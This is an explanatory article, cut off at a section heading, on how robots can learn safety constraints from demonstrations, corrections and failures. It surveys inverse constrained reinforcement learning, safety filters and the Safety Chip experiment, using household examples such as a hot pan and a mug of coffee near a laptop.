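# Learning Robot Safety Constraints from Demonstrations, Corrections and Failures

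## What a safety constraint is and where a robot can learn one

A safety constraint is a condition on a robot's actions, or on the situations it gets into, that must hold whatever task the robot is doing. Engineers have long written such conditions by hand, for example as a speed limit on an arm that works near people. This is harder in homes, where the limits people observe depend on what a cup contains, who is in the room and what happened a minute ago, and few people could write them all out. Researchers therefore try to learn constraints from data, which can come from people doing a task acceptably, people stepping in to correct the robot, and simulated or real accidents. They call the problem of learning unknown limits from behaviour that already obeys them inverse constraint learning, or inverse constrained reinforcement learning when they solve it with reinforcement learning, which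 trains a system by trial and error on a numerical score.

Suppose a home robot sometimes carries a full mug of coffee and sometimes a hot pan from the kitchen to the living room, past a table with an open laptop and, most afternoons, a small child on the floor. Nobody in the household would carry the mug over the keyboard or swing the pan past the child's head, but nobody has written these rules down. The rules also depend on the state of the object, since an empty mug can cross the keyboard and a cold pan can't burn the child.

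Some home robots already have hand-written limits, but these are blunt. The company 1X opened preorders for its humanoid home robot NEO at the end of October 2025. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that NEO cannot pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. 1X also blocks cooking altogether for the first owners. Rules like these would protect the child from the hot pan by stopping the robot from handling the pan at all. Owners can also mark rooms that the robot must stay out of, but SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* points out that the robot then can't clean those rooms, such as the bathroom.

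### The constrained decision problem

The formal version needs a few terms. A *state* $s$ is everything relevant about the robot and its surroundings at one moment, such as where the arm is, where the child is, and how full the mug is. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that an empty cup and a cup of water call for different motions near electronics. A robot whose state omits the contents of the cup cannot tell the two cases apart. An *action* $a$ is a command, such as a velocity for each joint. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one whole trip with the mug. A *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores how well a step serves the task, and a *policy* $\pi$ is the robot's rule for picking an action in each state.

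To express a constraint in the same terms, researchers attach a second number to each step, a constraint cost $c(s,a)$. It is zero when the step is acceptable and positive when it is not. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, then pose the robot's problem as follows, for constraints numbered $i$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \epsilon_i$$

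In words: find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected constraint cost stays within a budget $\epsilon_i$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. (Liu and colleagues also add a bonus for randomness in the policy, which lets the same mathematics describe people who choose well but not perfectly.)

A constraint is hard if its budget is the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero. Since costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if violations have zero probability. If the budget is higher, the constraint is soft, and some trajectories may violate it as long as the average cost stays within the budget.

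Suppose a trip has a cost of 1 whenever coffee drips on the laptop, and ignore discounting. A budget of 0.01 then permits a drip on one trip in a hundred, which a household might accept. But it also permits an accident with a cost of 50 on one trip in 5,000, because the average cost is the same. A soft constraint limits only this average, not how the harm is spread across trips. That may be acceptable for drips, but it plainly isn't for the pan and the child, where the budget should be zero.

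### Why the constraint is kept apart from the reward

A simpler scheme would drop the constraint and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot does something dangerous. This can work well for any single task, because with the right weight $\lambda$, the constrained problem is equivalent to maximising $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the reward and $c$ is the constraint cost. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that learning one combined reward makes training more stable.

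A constraint and a penalty can explain the same demonstrations but lead the robot to act differently when the task changes. A small worked example in the survey can be applied to the mug. The short route, over the laptop, earns 10 points, the long route round the table earns 9, and the person demonstrating always takes the long one. This choice could mean that the space over the laptop is off limits, or that crossing it carries a penalty a little larger than 1, say 1.5, which reduces the short route to 8.5. If the task changes so that the long route earns only 8, perhaps because someone is in a hurry for the coffee, a robot that learned the penalty carries the mug over the laptop, since that route still earns 8.5. A robot that learned the constraint takes the long route however few points it earns.

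Whether that behaviour is right depends on why the person went round. If the laptop was off limits, the constraint carries over correctly and the penalty fails. If the person only slightly preferred the longer route, the constraint turns a mild preference into a prohibition, and the robot won't deliver the coffee when a suitcase blocks the long way. The argument for separate constraints is therefore strongest where people would not trade the limit against anything else, and much weaker for habits and manners.

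Keeping the constraint separate from the task is also practical, because a separate piece of software can then check every action against it, including the actions of a policy that was not trained to be careful.

### Safety filters and shields

That piece of software is a *safety filter*. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides it into three parts. A *monitor* checks whether the task policy's proposed action would preserve safety. A *fallback policy* can keep the robot inside the safe set. An *intervention scheme* replaces the proposed action whenever the monitor rejects it. In the pan example, the monitor would check each proposed arm motion against the child's position, and the fallback might hold the pan level and draw it back over the counter. If the robot starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, and the filter rejects every action that fails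 the check, the robot stays safe indefinitely.

The filter has to act before the harm occurs, since a pan already swinging fast may be impossible to stop in time. The states from which a given robot can no longer avoid the harm form its backward reachable tube. This set depends on the robot's strength and speed, although the harm does not. *CrossSafe* (2026) is based on a related hypothesis, that robots largely share the reasoning behind a constraint but need different actions to satisfy it, depending on their bodies. Its learned filter lowered collision rates in simulation even on robot types it was not trained on, but the rates stayed fairly high and the filter has no formal guarantee.

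A filter that enforces a temporal-logic rule, which is a formal rule about order and time such as "never" or "not until", is called a *shield*. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves that, under stated conditions, such a filter keeps the rule satisfied under any task policy and steps in only when the policy would otherwise break it. Separating the filter from the task policy also saves work. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), the researchers froze a finished policy for a robot hand and trained a filter on top of it in about four hours.

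According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a safety filter needs up-to-date state estimates, corrective actions that the robot can physically carry out, and a fallback for when its computation fails. Most existing filters also handle only one constraint. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) point out that engineers must redesign or retrain these filters when safety requirements change between users or places. Their filter takes the constraint as a sentence, but it generalized only partly to constraints absent from its training.

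### The Safety Chip experiment

An experiment from 2023 shows what enforcement adds to telling a robot the rules. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, worked with robots whose plans came from a large language model, GPT-4 in its June 2023 version. Their system handles a rule in these steps:

1. A person writes the rule in English, for example "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book".
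2. A language model translates it into linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until".
3. An expert reads the formula and confirms that it means what the person intended.
4. A program joins all the formulas and compiles them into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks which rules the robot has satisfied so far and which are still open.
5. Each time the planner proposes an action, the monitor runs it through the automaton. If the action would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and sends the planner an explanation, and the planner proposes something else.

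The team tested 20 household tasks in a simulated home, with up to five rules each. They then tested Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, on two tasks with up to ten rules each, in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. The comparison system had the same rules as text in its prompt, with nothing to enforce them. *Safety rate* is the share of runs in which the robot never broke a rule. The simulation figures below come from the more realistic of two sets of trials, in which the robot handled objects as well as moving between rooms.

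| System | Simulation: task success | Simulation: safety rate | Spot: task success | Spot: safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 94% | 30% | not run | not run |
| Rules as text in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 98% | 34% |
| Language model writes the robot's program | not run | not run | 53% | 55% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 88% | 94% | not run | not run |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

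Spot did equally well at the task with rules given as text and with enforced rules, but the safety rate was 34% with text rules and 100% with enforced ones. With fewer than five rules, the system with text rules stayed safe in 75% of runs, and with more than five it never did. In three other tests, the rules contradicted the task. Safety Chip stopped without breaking a rule, while both comparison systems carried on with the task and broke the rules.

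The 100% is less notable than the 34%. Yang and colleagues assumed correct formulas, gave every system access to the true state of the objects, and ruled out mechanical failure. Under those conditions, a monitor that blocks every violating action will score 100% more or less by construction. The experiment did show that blocking actions did not reduce task success. It also showed that GPT-4 kept poorly to a long list of written rules, though that does not measure a current language model. The physical trials were few, with each task run twice. The row with unchecked formulas matters most for a robot that learns its constraints. A filter enforces whatever constraint it has, and where the translation was wrong, both safety and task success fell.

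### Missed hazards and false alarms

A learned constraint can be wrong in two ways. A *missed hazard* is an unsafe state that the constraint labels safe, such as the pan at the height of the child's face. A *false alarm* is a safe state that it labels unsafe, such as an empty mug over the keyboard. Tsai and colleagues give an example of how a hazard gets missed. The requirement is not to spill the hot drink on any person or animal, but someone implements a rule that leaves out the dog.

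The two errors differ in price. A burn is irreversible and happens to someone who had no say in the matter, whereas a needless detour costs a few seconds. Suppose the robot can estimate the probability $p$ that a state is unsafe, and write $C_m$ for the harm of a missed hazard and $C_f$ for the nuisance of a false alarm. Avoiding the state is the better bet whenever $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f$, which means whenever

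$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If burning the child is a thousand times worse than a detour, which is surely an underestimate, the robot should avoid any state with more than about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. If wetting a laptop is fifty times worse, the threshold is about 2%. The same robot therefore needs different degrees of caution for different constraints, and a single accuracy figure that counts missed hazards and needless detours equally would hide this.

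False alarms also cause problems, however, and some of them make the robot less safe. A robot that stops halfway is still holding the pan, and Tsai and colleagues argue that safety then includes getting the load to a stable place. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes how interventions can also push a learned policy into situations that were rare in its training. Its next action there may be worse than the one the filter blocked. A constraint also can't be judged by missed hazards alone, because one that forbids every action misses no hazards but prevents the robot from doing its task.

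### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence can teach a robot its constraints, and they leave different things out.

- **Demonstrations** are recorded trajectories of a person doing the task acceptably; they show which states and actions are fine, and leave open whether the person stayed away from the rest because it was dangerous or because there was no reason to go there.
- **Corrections**, such as a push on the arm as the mug nears the laptop, show that something was wrong at that moment and which direction was better, but not which feature the person had in mind (the distance, the height, the tilt of the mug), nor whether the worry was damage or mere taste.
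- **Simulated violations** show what no family would agree to stage, a thousand ruined keyboards and as many burns, and they omit every hazard that the simulator's builders did not model.
- **Real failures** show harm that this robot can in fact cause in this home, but a single spill rarely reveals its own cause, and someone has already paid for the lesson.

Demonstrations are the usual starting point because they are the only kind of data that requires neither an accident nor a robot already at work, but they are badly ambiguous. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a path that bends between start and goal, and three forbidden regions that would each fit it. Two of the regions lie where the person had little reason to go anyway. The third, in the middle, blocks the direct path, and only it explains why the person took extra steps.

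## Inferring constraints from the rewards demonstrators give up

If a person who prefers short routes carries a mug the long way round a table, the extra steps are evidence that something probably ruled out the shorter route. The robot can infer this only if it already knows the person's goal. Someone who went round the table to pick up the post gave up nothing, and a robot that didn't know about the post would wrongly infer a constraint from the detour.

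A small calculation turns the size of the sacrifice into a probability. Suppose the route past the laptop takes 5 steps, the detour takes 9, and there are no other routes. The usual model of a person who chooses well but not perfectly, the maximum-entropy model, makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its reward. If the reward is minus the number of steps, then without any constraint

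$$P(\text{detour})=\frac{e^{-9}}{e^{-5}+e^{-9}}\approx 0.018$$

so the person would take the detour about once in 56 trips. Now forbid the cell beside the laptop. The short route disappears and the probability of the detour rises to 1, so a single demonstration favours the constraint by 56 to 1.

That ratio is only as reliable as the model, which multiplies the reward by a setting, $\beta$, that represents how strongly the person avoids extra steps. At $\beta=0.5$, the same detour favours the constraint by only 8 to 1. At $\beta=1$, if the detour takes 6 steps instead of 9, the ratio is less than 4 to 1. Repeated trips multiply the odds only if they are independent, which they aren't if the person goes round out of habit. More worryingly, this kind of evidence is weak for one of the constraints that matter most, keeping a hot pan away from a child, because the person gives up almost no reward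 by holding the pan a little further away.

### From a list of forbidden cells to a neural network

In 2020 Scobee and Sastry built an algorithm on this comparison for grid worlds, which are environments made of separate cells, like a chessboard. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a search for the constraint set $C$ that makes the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ most probable:

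$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau_i)}{Z_C}$$

Here $r(\tau_i)$ is the total reward of the $i$-th demonstrated trajectory, $\mathbb{1}_C$ is 1 if $C$ permits the trajectory and 0 if it does not, and $Z_C$ is the sum of $e^{\beta r}$ over every trajectory that $C$ permits. The algorithm starts with nothing forbidden and repeatedly forbids the state-action pair whose prohibition raises the probability most. As long as $C$ permits the demonstrations, the numerator stays the same, so a new prohibition can raise the probability only by removing undemonstrated trajectories from $Z_C$. The increase is largest when those trajectories have a high reward.

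This scoring rule has no stopping point, so it can favour constraints that forbid safe behaviour. If the example had a harmless third route behind the sofa, also 9 steps long, forbidding the laptop cell would raise the probability of the demonstrated detour from 0.018 to 0.5. Forbidding the sofa route as well would raise it to 1. Scobee and Sastry look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. In this example, that would mean accepting the laptop constraint, which raises the probability 28-fold, and rejecting the sofa constraint, which only doubles it.

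The algorithm also has to consider every pair of state and action separately and know in advance what each action does. A robot arm moves through a continuous space, so Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden pairs with a neural network. Its output $\zeta(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed. Training alternates between two jobs:

1. Train a policy in a simulator to earn as much reward as possible while the current network forbids almost all violations.
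2. Adjust the network so that its output rises on the steps the demonstrators took and falls on the steps this policy took.

An extra term pulls every output towards 1 to keep the number of learned constraints small. The simulator includes the task but not the constraint. The method does not need explicit equations of motion.

They tested the method on two simulated walking robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". Both find it easier to run backwards, and the hidden constraint forbade them to go more than 3 units in that direction. With the learned constraints, both robots earned as much reward as the expert. The team then transferred the ant's constraint to a simple point-shaped robot with a different task, and to an ant with two disabled legs. Only the robots using the team's constraint matched the expert's reward. Robots using constraints from two comparison methods had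 no violations, but they earned less reward than a robot that ignored constraints, apparently because those constraints forbade far too much.

Peng and Billard (2024) cast doubt on part of this result in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*. They re-ran the original code on the cheetah and measured the learned forbidden region by intersection over union, which is the area that the learned and true regions share divided by the area that they cover together. On this measure the network did no better than a plain classifier that Anwar and colleagues had ranked far below it. The classifier's policy had earned less reward because of a detail in policy training. The classifier's output sat at 0.5 on states that both the expert and the policy visited, and because the budget for violations was zero, the penalty kept growing. When Peng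 and Billard counted only outputs below 0.2 as violations, the gap in reward eventually closed. They did not repeat the transfer tests. Still, a difference in the final policies' scores can come from the training procedure rather than the learned constraint.

### When the demonstrators sometimes slip

Under the formula above, if a single trajectory in $\mathcal{D}$ passes over the laptop, every constraint set that forbids passing over it has probability zero. One careless demonstration in a hundred would therefore teach the robot that carrying coffee over the laptop is fine.

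Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn a soft constraint instead, such as a limit of 3 units of energy that holds on average but not on every trip. They write $J(\pi,c)$ for the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ and $\beta$ for the budget (not the $\beta$ of the route model), and they keep a growing collection $\Pi$ of policies. First they find the best policy under the current cost function and add it to $\Pi$. Then they choose a new cost function:

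$$c^{*}=\arg\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;J(\pi,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_E,c)\le\beta$$

The objective makes the lowest cost among the policies found so far as high as possible, while keeping the expert $\pi_E$ within budget. Each round rules out another policy that earns its reward in a way the expert didn't. If only one policy earns the expert's reward, the procedure provably ends at the expert's behaviour. The implemented version replaces the lowest-cost policy with a weighted mixture of all the policies found so far, and loses that guarantee.

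The mean squared error between the learned and true constraints was between 0.02 and 0.08 on two 7-by-7 grids and two versions of a task in which a cart balances a pole. The method of Anwar and colleagues had errors between 0.11 and 0.27, though Gaurav and colleagues concede it may need more careful tuning for each constraint. Gaurav and colleagues also learned a constraint on speed and distance to the car ahead from recordings of real drivers on German highways. It placed fewer of the drivers' own states in the forbidden region than the alternatives did. This result only checks consistency with the recordings, since nobody knows the true constraint the drivers followed.

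A soft constraint introduces another ambiguity. If the family carries coffee over the laptop once in a hundred trips, the robot learns a budget that lets it do so equally often, whether the family considered that trip acceptable or a mistake.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the alternation between policy and constraint as a two-player game. One player is a policy that collects reward. The other is a constraint that tries to expose the difference between this policy and the expert. With $J$ again meaning the expected total over a trip, $r$ the known reward, $\lambda$ a penalty weight and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of constraints under consideration, they solve

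$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the policy that does best once violations carry a price. The outer part finds the constraint and the price under which the expert compares most favourably with that policy. In practice this becomes a loop:

1. Start with any candidate constraint.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can without incurring more cost, under this candidate, than the expert does.
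3. Pool the policies from all rounds so far, and choose the constraint that charges them the most relative to the expert.
4. Go back to step 2. At the end, keep the candidate that does best on held-out data.

With enough rounds, at least one candidate leads to a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint hardly more than the expert does. Kim and colleagues guarantee this for the demonstrated task, but they do not promise to recover the true constraint, since two constraints that differ only where the expert never goes fit the demonstrations equally well.

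With a single task, the loop tends to forbid too much. Researchers usually train policies with some built-in randomness, so over time a policy visits every state it can reach. The constraint is trained to penalize the policy for going where the expert did not, so it eventually penalizes every reachable state outside the expert's path. A robot that has only seen coffee carried from the kitchen to the living room would learn that the hallway is forbidden. It could still deliver coffee, but it would fail when asked to fetch laundry by way of the hallway.

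Using several tasks counters this, provided they share the same constraint and physical surroundings. The multi-task version trains one policy per task, each with its own reward and penalty weight, but all under one constraint. It considers only constraints that every expert satisfies. If one expert carries laundry through the hallway, the constraint cannot forbid the hallway. The prohibition on carrying a full mug over the keyboard remains, because no task involves doing that.

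Recovering the constraint exactly is unrealistic because it requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, each at the limit of what the constraint allows. On a 7-by-7 grid with four moves, that would be 196 experts. Kim and colleagues therefore also prove a weaker result. If the tasks are drawn at random from some distribution, then with enough of them the learned constraint gives nearly expert-level safety and reward on average over new tasks from that distribution. The result doesn't cover other kinds of tasks, so a household that demonstrated only carrying tasks gets no assurance about cleaning the oven.

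In their single-task experiments, the simulated ant had to obey a speed limit or stay on one side of a slanted line, and the learner received 20 expert trajectories. After ten rounds, the learned limit differed from the true one by 0.006 for speed and by less than 0.001 for position. An earlier method by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, which Kim and colleagues had to adapt for trips this long, had errors of 0.246 and 0.311, respectively. The near-perfect results depended on restricting the learner to straight-line limits on the right quantity, either speed or position.

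The multi-task test was a maze with walls that the ant could pass through at a cost of 1 per step. The demonstrations came from ten tasks, each with a different goal. After one round, the policies matched the experts' reward and violations across all ten tasks, and after more rounds the network had roughly recovered the walls. A network trained on one task learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then taking their average or maximum also failed. The comparison convincingly supports pooling the data before learning the constraint, but it did not test new tasks, because the learner had expert data for all ten goals.

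All of this requires a known reward for every task. Lindner and colleagues (2023) avoid that requirement by treating any behaviour that isn't a blend of the demonstrated ones as unsafe. Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted in this way can only replay what it saw and may do very badly at a new task.

### Sorting the good steps of a bad trip

When a policy earns more reward than the expert, its trajectory probably violated a constraint somewhere, but most of the trajectory is safe. For example, a robot carrying a mug from the kitchen may cross a hallway and then pass over a laptop, and only passing over the laptop is unsafe. A classifier trained to treat every step as unsafe will learn to classify the hallway as unsafe too.

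This is positive-unlabeled learning, in which a classifier is trained on some examples that are certainly positive and others that could be positive or negative. Here the positive examples are the demonstrated states, which are certainly safe. The unlabeled examples come from a policy trained in a simulator, and Peng and Billard keep only the trips that earn more reward than the demonstration from the same starting point. Methods that use the optimality conditions of a single demonstration don't need this extra data, but they require a differentiable model of the robot and its surroundings.

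The first version of their method assumes that every safe state had the same chance $f$ of appearing in the demonstrations. The probability that a state appears in them is then $f$ times the probability that it is safe. One can therefore train an ordinary classifier to tell demonstrated states from the policy's states and move its decision threshold from 0.5 to $0.5f$. With $f=0.4$, a state counts as unsafe only if the classifier's output is 0.2 or lower. But people do not visit the safe parts of a home evenly. A person making coffee crosses the hallway every time and never goes near the bookcase, so the method wrongly treats the area around the bookcase as unsafe.

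Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, drop this assumption and use distance instead. They treat a state on a high-reward trip as reliably unsafe if it lies further than a threshold from the nearest demonstrated states, then train a classifier to learn the boundary between these states and the demonstrations. The method needs safe and unsafe states to be cleanly separated, and someone has to choose the threshold well. If it is too small, the method forbids nearly every state that nobody demonstrated, and if it is too large, the method misses real hazards.

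Both versions also store the suspicious states from earlier rounds. Once the policy stops crossing the laptop, the new data contain no crossings. A network trained only on those data can forget that the region is forbidden, and the policy can then start crossing it again.

In a simulated reaching task where an arm had to avoid tall cylinders, a constraint learned from ten demonstrations covered 94% of the truly unsafe space, but only 48% of the space it forbade was actually unsafe. The resulting policy violated the true constraint in about 0.5% of its steps. Erring toward false alarms suits an arm with plenty of free room, but in a crowded kitchen, a constraint that forbids twice the necessary space may leave no path to the sink. In a second test, the arm had to infer speed limits from 30 demonstrations. The policy broke them in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for the method of Anwar and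 colleagues.

### Working from recorded data

The methods so far find the higher-reward alternatives by training a policy, which means letting it break the constraint, at least in simulation. An offline method, such as ICSDICE by Quan and colleagues (2024), has to find them in existing data. Liu and colleagues classify ICSDICE under distribution correction estimation, and list it as a method for environments with random outcomes and for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment.

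Distribution correction estimation is a general technique for working out from a log how often a policy that nobody has run would visit each state. It gives each recorded step a weight, which is above 1 if the new policy would take that step more often than it appears in the log and below 1 if less often. In constraint inference, these weights replace the simulator, because they can identify recorded behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's. Besides the demonstrations, the method needs a record of other behaviour, including some of the higher-reward steps that the expert declined. If no recorded trip crossed the laptop, the weights cannot show that crossing it would have been shorter. This is awkward in a household, because the log would have to include trips that broke the family's rules.

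### SafeQIL and human demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, train a policy directly, without trying to recover a constraint. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, uses a second network to estimate whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations. The robot receives the ordinary task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones, which grows as the state becomes less familiar. SafeQIL also caps the estimated long-run value of an action in an unfamiliar state, based on the value of a demonstrated step from a similar state. The cap prevents a shortcut through unfamiliar states from being valued much higher than what the demonstrator did, while an action that leads back to familiar states still earns credit.

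People steered simulated robots with a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations of each task. The tasks were to reach goals among hazards, circle within boundaries, press buttons with a car, and push an object with a car. The table gives the average reward and safety cost. VICRL learns a probability distribution over constraints, and the imitation method rewards a robot for resembling the demonstrations.

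| Task (reward / cost) | Person | No constraint | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 |
| Circle | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 |

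SafeQIL's cost was between 30% and 92% lower than the unconstrained policy's, and its reward did not collapse on the two car tasks as VICRL's did. But the human demonstrators finished every task at zero cost, while SafeQIL violated the constraints on all four and earned a negative reward on both car tasks. Its cost on the button task also varied widely between training runs, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 73. When the researchers removed the ceiling on values in the goal-reaching task, the average cost fell slightly, from 34 to 29, but varied much more between runs. This suggests that the ceiling makes the method's results more consistent rather than safer.

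The human demonstrators' clean record matters for the rest of this literature because most of its experts are not people. Kim and colleagues took their demonstrations from policies trained with the true constraint, as did Peng and Billard in the reaching task. These policies optimise exactly the reward that the learner assumes. They also all obey the same constraint, while the members of a family may not.

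### Four cups

None of the numbers above come from handling household objects. The grid, maze, circling and goal-reaching tasks are simulated navigation, and the cheetah and ant tasks are simulated locomotion. Cart-pole is a standard control exercise, the highway data are about cars, and the arm that reached past cylinders moved a point through simulated space.

In the test closest to a kitchen setting, Peng and Billard had an arm reach a target without coming close to four cups or passing over them. The method learned a forbidden region around the cups from example trajectories generated by a motion controller, and the arm still avoided the cups when the starting points and targets shifted. Peng and Billard report no success rate for this test and do not say whether the arm was physical. The region is defined only by position and does not account for what the cups contain.

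## Inferring constraints from the optimality of single demonstrations

Comparing a demonstration with what other policies would do requires a simulator or a large record of other behaviour. Another family of methods needs much less data because it assumes more about the demonstrator, namely that they did the task as well as some constraint allowed. If so, calculus can often be used to find the constraint from the point where it kept them from doing better.

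Suppose someone slides a mug along a desk towards a chair. The ideal spot is at $x=5$, in units of 10 centimetres, and leaving the mug at $x$ has a cost of $(x-5)^2$. There is a laptop further along, so the mug has to stay at or below a limit $T$, which the robot doesn't know. The person's problem is

$$\min_x\;(x-5)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le T$$

The solution has to satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for the best point under limits. They attach a number $\lambda$, called a multiplier, to the limit. In this problem there are four conditions:

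- $2(x-5)+\lambda=0$, so the pull towards the ideal spot exactly balances the push of the limit.
- $x\le T$, so the mug is on the permitted side.
- $\lambda\ge 0$, so the limit can only push the mug back.
- $\lambda\,(x-T)=0$, so the limit pushes only when the mug is right up against it.

If the person leaves the mug at 3, the first condition gives $\lambda=4$. Since $\lambda$ isn't zero, the last condition forces $T=3$, so one demonstration determines the limit exactly. If the person leaves the mug at 5, then $\lambda=0$, and the robot learns only that $T$ is at least 5, which leaves open that there may be no laptop. A mug left at 6 would need $\lambda=-2$, which the third condition rules out, so either the robot has the wrong cost function or the person was careless.

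The multiplier is the penalty weight $\lambda$ from the constrained decision problem. A robot that had no limit and minimised $(x-5)^2+4(x-3)$ would also stop at 3.

Unlike in the maximum-entropy model, the size of the sacrifice doesn't matter. A mug left at 4.9 gives $\lambda=0.2$ and fixes $T$ at 4.9 just as firmly. This would help with the hot pan and the child. But the method only works if the person is exactly optimal, and people don't place mugs to the nearest centimetre. Practical versions need some tolerance for imprecision, which makes small sacrifices hard to interpret again.

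### Sampling cheaper trajectories

A whole trip with a mug involves many positions, and the robot may have no formula for the forbidden region. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, used optimality without any multipliers. If a demonstration is the cheapest permitted way to do a task, every cheaper way must break a limit. Their algorithm has to know what cost the person was minimising, how the system moves, and the start and goal. It works as follows:

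1. Take a demonstration and consider the set of all trajectories that are physically possible, have the same start and goal, and cost less.
2. Sample from this set by *hit-and-run*. Start at one trajectory in the set, pick a random direction, move a random distance that way without leaving the set, and repeat. With enough repetitions the samples spread evenly over the whole set.
3. Divide the space into cells and give each cell $z$ a variable $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.
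4. Solve an integer program, which is a search for whole-number values that meet a list of conditions. Every cell on a demonstration must be 0, and every cheaper trajectory must pass through at least one cell that is 1.
5. Force each cell to 0 in turn and solve again. If no solution exists, the cell is unsafe under every explanation of the data, and it joins the guaranteed unsafe set.

The conditions in the fourth step are

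$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}}O(z)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper trajectory}}O(z)\ge 1$$

A trajectory that outperforms the demonstration reveals little if it passes through many unknown states, since any of them could be what makes it unsafe. With three unknown states, it eliminates at most an eighth of the possible unsafe sets. The method therefore also samples replacements for short segments of the demonstration and keeps the rest fixed. If only one state differs from the demonstration, that state must be unsafe, which can eliminate half of the possible unsafe sets.

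In a small test, the unsafe set was a U-shape on a 5-by-5 grid, which allows about 33.5 million possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations alone left 256 of them. Adding the lower-cost trajectories left 3. More demonstrations would not have separated those three, because no task has a lower-cost route through only one of the two cells still in doubt.

### What the guarantee covers

Chou and colleagues prove that the guaranteed set lies inside the true unsafe set if the cells line up with the edges of the unsafe set and every sampled trajectory has a recorded point in each cell it crosses. Without the second condition, the guaranteed set can extend past the true edge by up to the distance the system can travel during the longest sampled piece.

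This protects against false alarms but not missed hazards, because a cell outside the guaranteed set may be safe or merely undetermined. For the hot pan, missed hazards matter more. A robot that avoided only the guaranteed set could still swing the pan through undetermined space next to the child, so it would have to treat undetermined cells as forbidden too.

Their theory also limits how much of the unsafe region the robot can learn. If the system moves at most $\Delta x$ between recorded states, the guaranteed set extends at most $\Delta x$ into the unsafe region. To attribute a violation to one state, the robot must know that all the other states on the trajectory are safe, so the unsafe state must be within one step of a safe one. An arm that moves at half a metre per second, recorded ten times a second, could at best learn a 5-centimetre rim around the laptop, and with continuous recording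 it could learn only the boundary.

Learning the complete rim of the unsafe set would be enough to keep the mug out, but the robot often can't do this. If the cost is path length, a straight demonstration has no shorter alternative, so the robot learns nothing from it about the space on either side. For the same reason, the robot in the experiments couldn't identify the parts of the unsafe set along its long straight edges.

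To allow for imperfect demonstrations, the algorithm treats a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which the person may exceed the best cost. At $\delta=0.1$, a 9-step detour is enough to infer that a 5-step shortcut is unsafe. At $\delta=0.2$, the algorithm can infer nothing from a 6-step detour, since $6/1.2=5$ and the shortcut's cost is not lower than that. When people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees, the team treated trajectories below 90% of the driver's cost as certainly unsafe and assigned the rest a probability. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

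### Assuming a shape

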